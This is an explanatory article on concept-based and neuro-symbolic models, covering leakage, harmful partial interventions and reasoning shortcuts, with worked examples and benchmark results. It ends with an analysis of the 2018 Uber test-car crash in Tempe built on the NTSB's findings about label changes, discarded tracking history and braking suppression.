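Espinosa Zarlenga says researchers have no agreed, measurable definition of "interpretable", so claims that leakage makes models less interpretable can't be tested. He instead uses measures the field already has: whether the concepts are accurate, whether correcting them improves the decision, and whether the predictor's weights look sensible. A hybrid model can do well on all of these and still decide largely from unnamed numbers.

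The two positions may be fairly close. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that a future version could put the missing information in a component separate from the named scores. This would resemble the hybrid, except that the named scores would have to be clean. If the predictor were a weighted sum, an explanation could then show that the named concepts contributed 3 points to the total and the unnamed component 5. Readers would at least know how much of the decision remained unexplained, which they can't learn from a leaky score for "striped".

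### Correcting only some of the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty trains the model for the case where someone has corrected every concept, but few people will check 50 concepts for one photograph. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, examines what happens when people correct only a few.

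They first proved that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that a correction helps. For any error rate *p* below one half and any number *n*, they constructed a system that reports a concept wrongly with probability *p*. The system meets the localisation condition exactly, and its shortfall from sufficiency shrinks to zero as *p* does. Yet correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least *n* × *p*. With an error rate of 1% and *n* = 1,000, the increase is at least 10.

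The harm arises because a correction changes the concept but not the unnamed numbers. Suppose the encoder always misses the stripes on young birds of species A, and the unnamed numbers record that a bird is young. The predictor learns that "young and not striped" means species A. When someone corrects "not striped" to "striped", the predictor gets a combination that was not in its training data, and its answer could be anything.

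The theorem doesn't show how often such systems occur in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the handover alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the predictor. The experiments are more damaging to his proposal. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts from CUB and trained three hybrid models on each. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and tracked the average task error.

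Without an extra penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting them lowered it by 0.0019, so the penalty worked as he intended. But in 91.2% of the orders of correction, the average error at some point rose above its level before any corrections. Corrections did more harm when the list of concepts left out more relevant information.

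The 91.2% figure overstates the problem, because an order counts as harmful if the error rises above its starting level at any point, by any amount. The largest rise averaged only 0.0054. However, the errors are averaged over many photographs, so a correction that barely changes the average may still make the answer wrong for a particular bird. The orders were also random, whereas people would probably start with the concepts that look wrong.

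Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. It cut the largest rise to 0.0004. It also cut the share of harmful orders, in which the corrections had at some point done more harm than good, to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% for all three kinds of model.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to remove the cause by updating the unnamed numbers along with the concept. Their model learns how the two vary together. If the score for "striped" and an unnamed number each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, raising the score by 2 raises the expected value of the unnamed number by 1. They report that the model is more accurate than competing designs when the concept list is incomplete and that corrections still work, although a correction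 now also changes numbers that nobody can interpret.

### What each test of the handover establishes

Concept accuracy is the share of concepts a system identifies correctly. It's the first thing to check, because a system can reach correct answers from wrong concepts. But even when average accuracy is high, many cases can contain at least one error. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The standard model judged 97.5% of the concepts correctly, yet 25.4% of the boards had at least one wrong concept. With blurrier images, the figures were 92.3% and 58.7%. If the errors had been independent, about 50% and 89% of the boards would have had at least one, so the errors clustered on certain boards.

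Concept accuracy also doesn't show whether the predictor uses the concepts, but interventions can test this. If correcting the concepts improves the decisions, the predictor responds to them in a useful way, at least for the combinations of corrections tested. Other things may still influence it, as in the hybrid model.

The result also depends on who makes the corrections. In the robot benchmark, a simulated expert and a language model each gave the right answer for about 80% of the concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. The language model was guessing whether the robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

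Leakage measures estimate how much more the concept scores reveal than the true concepts would. A low result can mislead, because it can also occur when a model doesn't use its concept scores to decide. Skirzyński and colleagues measured task leakage in four designs and got 0.0523 for the standard model, 0.1084 for the leakiest and 0.0017 for one called ECBM, whose inter-concept leakage was zero to four decimal places. ECBM's leakage is low because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the type of robot from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores would therefore make a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The figures come from a single training run, but ECBM's low score follows from its design.

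A leakage measure can also test for the wrong information. On Shapes3D, the weakest pull that Almudévar and colleagues tried cut leakage to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%, even though the concepts alone supported only about 30%. They had measured leakage about the colours of the wall and floor, while the task was to name a shape. Conversely, a model can have high leakage that doesn't affect its decisions. One design they tested on MPI3D had leakage of 28.2%, about the same as the ordinary model. It rounds its scores to yes or no before deciding, so the leaked information never reaches the predictor, and its accuracy was only 24.2%.

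Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by its effect on accuracy. They take the model's accuracy and subtract the best accuracy possible using only the true concepts. Suppose the only concept is "top", and T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are equally common. The best possible accuracy using that concept is 33%, so a model that gets 80% must be using other information. A positive result is strong evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. If the best possible accuracy using the true concepts is 90%, a model that predicts concepts badly could leak a good deal and still reach only 85%.

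The most direct way to test whether the named concepts account for a decision is to replace each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer. A score of 0.58 for "striped" becomes 1 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0, so no reported concept changes. If the decision changes, it depended on something besides the reported answers. Skirzyński and colleagues ran this test on robots, using concepts written by a language model. The standard kind of model for such concepts lost 7.8 percentage points of accuracy on the robots they intervened on, exactly as much as when they supplied the true values. ECBM lost 42.3 points, revealing a problem that the leakage measures had missed.

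A hybrid model could still pass, because the test leaves the model's 500 unnamed numbers unchanged. The designers would also have to replace these numbers with those from a different photograph and count how many decisions change.

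## Fixed rules applied to what a neural network reports

The networks that identified the parts of birds learned from photographs in which people had labelled the concepts. Such labels are expensive, so designers often do without them. They write the rules that lead from concepts to a decision themselves, and train the network only on the correct decisions. Researchers call this combination *neuro-symbolic*. A neural network takes an image and outputs a probability for each concept, and fixed logical rules turn those probabilities into a decision. The rules are the outer system, which anyone can read, and the network is the opaque subsystem.

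Correct rules and correct decisions may not ensure correct concepts, though designers hope they will. Several sets of concepts may lead to the same decision, and the network may learn a wrong one. This is called a reasoning shortcut. Unlike leakage, it can occur even when the network outputs only yes or no.

### A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. People write the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" for a self-driving car. The network has to learn both concepts from dashcam images labelled only "stop" or "go". The table shows what three different networks might report.

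| On the road | Right decision | Correct network | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Red light | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Both | Stop | Both | Both | Red light |

All three networks lead to the right decision every time, and training does not favour the correct one. A common method, DeepProbLog, computes the probability of "stop" by adding up the probabilities of the combinations of concepts that require stopping. If one network assigns a probability of 90% to a red light and 20% to a pedestrian, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 92%. A network that swaps the two probabilities also gets 92%. Training rewards a high probability for the right decision, so both networks get the same reward. More images wouldn't change this, because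 the table already covers every situation.

When a pedestrian steps out and there is no traffic light, the car with the swapped network stops and reports "red light" as the reason. This explanation is faithful to the rule, because the network's report of a red light did trigger it, but that report was false.

The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an autonomous ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may go in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When there is a pedestrian on the road and no red light, the swapped and merged networks both report a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The swapped network also makes the ambulance wait at a red light when the road is empty. These failures occur even though both rules are correct and the network works exactly as it did in the car.

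A car that only ever uses the original rule would lose only its explanations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, likewise says that reasoning shortcuts don't matter if people only need accurate decisions that obey the rules, under the conditions the network was trained for.

Most tests for concept bottleneck models would miss the swap. Rounding the network's scores to yes or no changes nothing if they are already at one extreme or the other. Correcting all the concepts doesn't change any decisions either, since the decisions were already right. But correcting only one concept can be disastrous. If someone sees that there is no red light and removes "red light" from the swapped network's report, the rule no longer makes the car stop, and it drives at the pedestrian.

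### Six ways to read five digits

Arithmetic shows how many shortcuts a small task allows. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one image at a time, and a fixed rule adds up the two digits it reports. The training data contain only four sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

Let *t* be the digit the network reports for an image of a 4. To get the last two sums right, the network has to read 6 as 10 − *t* and 8 as 12 − *t*. The other two sums then require it to read 2 as *t* − 2 and 0 as *t* − 4. All five readings must lie between 0 and 9, so *t* can be any digit from 4 to 9.

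| Reads 0 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 6 as | Reads 8 as | Answer to 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

All six readers get the four training sums right, but only the first reads the digits correctly. The last one outputs 12 for 0 + 2.

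Testing the network on new pairs may not reveal the problem. All six readers also answer 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 correctly, because any errors they make in reading the two digits cancel out in the sum. Adding those two sums to the training data would therefore rule out none of the readers, while adding 0 + 2 = 2 would leave only the correct one.

These sums are half of *MNIST-EvenOdd*, a standard benchmark built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The other half, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, also allows six readings, so the whole task has 6 × 6 = 36 readings, of which 35 are wrong. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives 49 shortcuts for the whole task. That is the number of readings, including the correct one, if the network can also read an image as 10.

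### What makes a task ambiguous

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues includes a formula for counting shortcuts. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in an image, β the rule that turns a combination into a decision, and α a way of reading images that turns each true combination into a reported one. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of α with β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data) − 1

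In the driving example, the network has to report "neither" correctly, but it can report any of the three "stop" combinations for each of the three situations that require stopping. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings. The formula subtracts 1 for the correct reading, which leaves 26 shortcuts. In general, *M* combinations that lead to the same decision multiply the number of readings by *M* to the power of *M*. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of readings rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

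The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, what training rewards, and which readings the network's design allows. In the digit example, letting the network see both images at once raises the count from six to 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969, because it could then report any two digits with the right total for each of the four training pairs.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on sums of two digits, with every possible pair in the training data. They trained 30 networks to near-perfect accuracy with each of three methods. Between 82.9% and 100% of the networks learned shortcuts, depending on the method, when they saw both images together, but none did when they processed each image separately. Dashcam images are harder to divide up, because someone first has to locate the pedestrian and the traffic light in the picture.

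The formula counts only networks that misread a combination the same way every time. A network can also mix several shortcuts, and there are infinitely many such mixtures. But for DeepProbLog and similar methods, a count of zero rules out the mixtures too. The proof assumes that the image always reveals the true concepts and that the rules always give the right decision.

Real data don't quite meet the second assumption. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found that a stop rule based on six concepts agreed with the actions recorded in a set of driving images in 97.1% of cases. In the other 2.9%, a network that reported the true concepts would get the decision wrong, so training would push it to misreport them.

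High accuracy on decisions can't guarantee accurate concepts in an ambiguous task. Yang and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in 2024, and the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues presents it. The theorem uses the *knowledge complexity* of a task, the average number of combinations that a correct decision rules out. "Go" rules out three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light, and "stop" rules out one. If half the images say "go", the knowledge complexity is 2. Whenever the knowledge complexity is less than the number of combinations minus one, which is 3 here, some network makes no error on decisions but has an unlimited error on concepts.

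The error can be "unlimited" because the theorem measures it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts. If that probability is 1%, the error is 4.6. At 0.01% it is 9.2, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

The overview also describes a more encouraging result for networks that read each input separately. Their concept error shrinks along with their decision error if two copies of one concept always give a different answer from two copies of any other. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and the other doubles all have different totals. For two images, the limit on the concept error is proportional to the square root of the decision error, so cutting the decision error to a hundredth cuts the limit to a tenth. The four training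 sums include no doubles, so this result does not apply to them.

### Right decisions and wrong concepts in practice

Marconato and colleagues scored decisions and concepts separately, using the F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and is 100% when there are none. They compared DeepProbLog with two other methods. Semantic Loss has a network predict both the concepts and the decision, and penalises it when these predictions break the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

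| Task | Method | F1 on decisions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic Loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Even and odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Driving | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |

Random guessing would get about 10% of digits right, but a network that learns a shortcut can score near zero. Of the six readings in the table, every wrong one misreads all five digits by the same amount, so a network that learns such a shortcut gets every digit wrong.

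The driving results come from BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images of complicated scenes. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), people labelled each image with the possible actions (forward, stop, left or right) and 21 yes-or-no concepts. The set has about 16,000 images for training and 4,500 for testing.

Shortcuts don't fully explain the low score of 39.4%. Even with concept labels the network reached only 60.5%, so some of these concepts are hard to recognise, and some of the labels are poor. But the 21-point difference is large, and without concept labels the network reported the same combination of concepts for every scene that called for certain actions. The version without concept labels also scored 3.2 points higher on decisions, so anyone looking only at decisions would have picked the network with the worse concepts.

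The evidence that networks learn shortcuts comes mostly from benchmarks like these. The 2026 overview says it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications.

### Checking the rules before training

Designers can check a task for ambiguity before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to check whether a task has any solution besides the intended one.

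In the paper's first example, a network has to match images of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to those four digits, using each digit once. The only other constraints are that the first and last images add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight matchings fit. The paper claims that labelling the image of 1 reduces these to four, but only two remain, because the label also determines which image is 2 and leaves only 0 and 3 to be swapped. Four would be correct if several images could share a digit, but then there would be 16 matchings to start with.

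A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts; if the rules still hold, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task can pass this test and still have a shortcut, because the rules may still hold when three or more concepts are rotated. Suppose a network learns the colours of a traffic light only from their order, which is red, green, amber, then red again. Swapping two colours would reverse the order, so the task passes the test. But the network could label red as green, green as amber and amber as red, and the order would still be right.

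The solver also catches rotations, and the paper proves that its answer is always correct. But it may take very long, because deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is always fast. Counting the shortcuts or finding the smallest repair is also hard. A simpler repair method adds one constraint at a time and needs at most as many rounds as there are wrong matchings.

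The analysis also bounds how many concept labels a designer would need. In favourable cases each label halves the remaining matchings, so three labels would reduce eight matchings to one. In the worst case, someone has to label every concept on which the matchings disagree.

### What the remedies cost and how well they work

The easiest remedies to apply need no new labels. A *reconstruction* penalty requires the network to redraw the image from the concepts it reports, so it can't give two different digits the same name. In the table of six readings, this would eliminate the four wrong readers that merge digits, but not the last one, which reads every digit as a different wrong digit. An *entropy* term encourages the network to use all the concepts about equally often. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026)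 propose encoding the rules and constraints in a single matrix, and find that how designers connect rules to a network strongly affects whether it learns shortcuts.

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy. In the example with four sums, one label would be enough in theory, because only the correct reader reads 0 as 0. In practice, labels alone helped little with the even and odd sums. The table gives the concept F1 scores that Marconato and colleagues measured.

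| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Concept labels and entropy | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

The counting formula covers only networks that fit the training data perfectly, and training may not produce such a network. With concept labels alone, DeepProbLog scored only 84.9% on the sums.

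Labels can also fail because a flexible network may get the labelled combinations of concepts right and misread the others. To rule out every shortcut, designers may need labels for all possible combinations. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, while the driving data has 16,000 training images.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses *prototypes* to learn more from a few labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. The prototype for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples, and the network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 4, the nearer one gets a probability of e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 95%. An ordinary network learns from an unlabelled image only what satisfies the rules, whereas a network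 with prototypes also learns from the image's resemblance to the labelled examples.

With just one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score on concepts rose from 4% to 96% on the even and odd sums, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a logic task about images of geometric shapes. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster around one prototype. This is reasonable for handwritten digits, but pedestrians look very different in the dark, in a crowd or half hidden by a van. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report significant improvements on the driving data too. However, of the ten strategies the 2026 overview compares, researchers had tried four on those data, including prototypes and concept labels, and none prevented all shortcuts.

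Designers can also train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. In the example with four sums, they could add products. The six readers give 0, 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 for 0 × 6, so only the correct reader gets the product right. Marconato and colleagues tried this on three pairs of digits. Networks trained only on sums scored about 0% on concepts, and those trained only on products scored between 37.6% and 78.1%. Networks trained on both scored at least 98.3% with all three methods.

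The ambulance rule could do the same for the car if the designers also recorded, for every image, whether an ambulance should stop in an emergency. It should stop only if there is a pedestrian, so the network would have to report pedestrians correctly. That would leave four of the 27 possible readings. Three would still be wrong, but only about the traffic light, and only when a pedestrian was also there. But someone has to supply the extra decisions, and it isn't always clear which second task would help. Asking which of two digits is larger, for instance, may eliminate one shortcut and leave another.

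If some ambiguity remains, the network's output can at least show that a concept is uncertain. The BEARS method trains several networks that all make the right decisions, and rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts. If one network gives a pedestrian a probability of 99% and another, with the concepts swapped, gives 1%, the average is 50%, which warns people not to rely on that concept. If both give the green light a high probability, the average stays high. According to the 2026 overview, 5 to 10 networks are enough, and people can save effort by labelling only the concepts on which the networks disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

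A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because most designs treat the concepts as independent. If it assigned a 50% probability each to a pedestrian and a red light, there would be a 25% chance that neither was present, so the probability of "stop" would be only 75%. Training penalises that lower probability and pushes the network towards certainty about one of the concepts, even if it is the wrong one.

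There are many more possible shortcuts if the system also learns its rules. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe a system that must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can get every training pair right by reporting 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, then subtracting the second number from the first. For the missing kind of pair, this gives −1 instead of 1. The researchers found that the usual remedies often failed for such systems, even in combination.

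### Why proving the rules correct doesn't help

Engineers can prove that the car obeys its rule by going through the four combinations of concepts and confirming that the car stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian. They can also prove that the ambulance never drives on in an emergency when the network reports a pedestrian. Both proofs are valid even for the network that swaps pedestrians and red lights, although the ambulance then drives at people.

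The proofs cover the pedestrians that the car's perception network reports, but the engineers want to know about real ones. Proving anything about real pedestrians would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can write down. *Neuro-symbolic verification* therefore uses a trained network as the definition. If that network has learned the same shortcut as the perception network, the proof shows only that the two networks agree, even where both are wrong. A proof can allow for mistakes if it includes a model of the perception network's errors, as one analysis of an aircraft taxiing system does, but someone has to measure those errors first.

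Measuring the network's error rates takes far fewer labels than training it, as long as engineers choose the right images. A random sample may contain few scenes with only one of the two concepts, so they should collect images with a pedestrian and no red light. If the network correctly reports the pedestrian and no red light in 300 random images of this kind, its error rate for such scenes is probably below 1%. With an error rate of 1% or more, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

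## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system was in control, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

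The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. These records show what the perception system output at each moment and how the planner used that output.

### Labels, goals and tracking history

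The perception system combined data from eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It tracked each object it detected, calculated its speed and heading, and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The planner used this information to forecast where the object would go, then steered or slowed the car if its path crossed the object's. The planner is the outer system, because the NTSB could describe its rules. It relies on the label and track handed over by the perception system, which is the opaque subsystem.

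The label determined what the planner expected an object to do:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally follow the lane.
- An "other" object had no goal. The planner treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the planner could forecast a crossing from her speed if the label stayed "pedestrian".

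The planner also used the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). But when the perception system changed an object's label, the planner stopped using the positions recorded under the old label. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the investigation's public file, describes the same rule.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The radar supplied the first label in the table, and the lidar supplied all the others.

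| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
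| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast placed Herzberg outside the car's path. The planner then prepared to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had begun to slow down a little earlier, but only for a right turn on its planned route.

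### What the discarded positions were worth

The NTSB's road measurements allow a rough estimate of what the planner lost by starting again. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the lane to the car's left, which began about 20 feet from the kerb. She had therefore covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second. At that speed, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The lidar detected her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

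A straight line through two positions would therefore have given a good forecast 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 243 feet away. The system limited braking to 0.71 g (7 m/s²) and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Even within these limits, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet.

But keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had just stayed the same from one entry to the next, so the planner had some history to use, but it still forecast that she would travel along the lane. These histories covered only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, in which she moved less than 2 feet sideways, and the goal that came with the label apparently outweighed that movement. A longer history might have changed the forecast, but the records don't show how much weight the planner would have given it.

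The final forecast put her in the car's path, probably for the wrong reason. She was by then in the car's lane, and the planner seems to have treated her as a bicycle that would travel along it. The false label led to a correct alarm, as it does in the network that stops for a pedestrian it reports as a red light.

### The second in which the car withheld braking

The system defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than its limits allowed. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. This gave the system time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over, although the system didn't alert her. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

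After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, it selected the gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the records don't show whether the slowdown started before the operator grabbed the wheel.

By a rough calculation, braking immediately within the existing limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the braking had little time to build up. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Suppressing the brakes made the collision worse, but the system had already lost most of the time available for avoiding it because its forecasts were bad.

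Uber's designers allowed for false emergency alarms by making the car wait a second before acting on one. They made no similar allowance for changing object labels. The planner accepted every new label and discarded the object's old track, even when the label alternated several times in about a second.

### Separating the handover from the other causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

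The contributing causes included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had no safety division, rarely reviewed videos of its operators, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

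The NTSB found that the labelling failure was a limitation Uber should have anticipated and managed. The planner also had no goal to assign to pedestrians away from crosswalks, which is harder to excuse than a wrong label. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators for such encounters.

Several tests changed part of the situation to see whether the crash would still have happened:

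- Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.
- Uber ran the crash data through its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, forecast her crossing, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

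The newer software kept the tracking history, allowed for crossings away from crosswalks, no longer suppressed braking and included other changes, so the second result doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the history. To measure that effect, engineers would have to change only the history rule in the old software and replay the same data.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) develops methods for finding explanations of this kind in recorded failures, and evaluates them in two driving simulators. It calls a set of elements in the record a sufficient explanation if they would produce the failure however the other elements changed. By that standard, neither the changing labels nor the operator's inattention is a sufficient explanation of the crash on its own, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented it and a better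 planner could have stopped the car without her. The paper also uses necessary explanations to find ways of avoiding a failure, and notes that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other.

### What the log explains

The log explains much of the planner's behavior. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car didn't brake because the planner predicted that a vehicle would continue along the next lane. At 2.6 seconds, the planner treated Herzberg as stationary because her label had just changed. These explanations are more trustworthy than a later reconstruction because the system recorded its forecasts as it drove.

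Even the planner wasn't fully readable. At both 2.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact, the perception system had just changed the pedestrian's label to "bicycle" and no history was available. The planner forecast that she would stay still the first time and assigned her a goal the second time. The rule about labels doesn't explain the difference, and the NTSB notes that the forecasts depended on many other factors.

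The log is much less informative about the perception system. It shows when the labels changed and which sensor the new ones came from, but not why they changed. At one point the NTSB says that because Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, the system never labelled her a pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with the rules described in the same report, which allowed the label "pedestrian" away from a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk explains why the system would not have assigned a pedestrian the goal of crossing, but not why it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

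Engineers could investigate what caused the labels by running the original perception software on the recorded data and changing one thing at a time, such as removing the bicycle to see whether the label becomes "pedestrian". Uber's replay with newer software showed that a later version worked better, but it did not show what caused the original version's errors.

The published timeline also lists only the top-scoring label at each moment. A reader would see the same entry whether the perception system had rated "vehicle" at 51% and "pedestrian" at 49%, or at 99% and 1%. A log meant as evidence should therefore keep the scores for the rejected labels, along with the sensor data and the software version.

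Who keeps the log also matters. Uber gave the NTSB the data on labels and forecasts and a playback of the sensor data. Investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's modules and found them consistent. But Volvo's collision-avoidance systems were off and recorded nothing about their operation, so they provided no second record of what was on the road.

### Subsystems that give one another reasons

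Uber's planner received labels without the reasons for them. Gilpin (2023), in *Accountability Layers*, proposes building complex machines from subsystems that exchange explanations of their behaviour in a common symbolic language. An internal explanation gives the reasons for one subsystem's behaviour, and other subsystems can use it in their decisions. A system-wide explanation links these reasons into an account for people, much like an explanation chain.

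In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin tested an early version of her monitoring system on a simulation of the Tempe crash. She modelled three subsystems: camera vision, lidar, and the controls for braking, steering and power. A monitor around each one checks its output against common-sense facts and rules, labels it reasonable or unreasonable, and explains why. For example, a monitor labels a person crossing the street reasonable and a street light crossing the street unreasonable.

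Another program, the synthesizer, checks the monitored outputs for conflicts and selects which subsystem to rely on. Its priorities, in order, are passenger safety, passengers' sense of safety, their comfort, and efficiency. For passenger safety, Gilpin wrote a rule that treats an object as a threat if it is large, nearby and moving.

In her simulation, the vision system alternated between the labels "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object". Its monitor flagged this as unreasonable because the only link between the three in the common-sense data was that they can be in the same place. The lidar detected a large moving object, which its monitor accepted. The synthesizer therefore relied on the lidar, discounted the vision system, and recommended that the car veer and slow down.

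Gilpin's simulation is slight evidence that the method would have helped in Tempe. She did not have the crash data, so she generated logs in CARLA, a driving simulator, and repeated one scenario three times. She assumed that the camera labels changed while the lidar output stayed steady. In the NTSB's timeline, however, the changing labels came from the lidar, the subsystem her synthesizer relied on.

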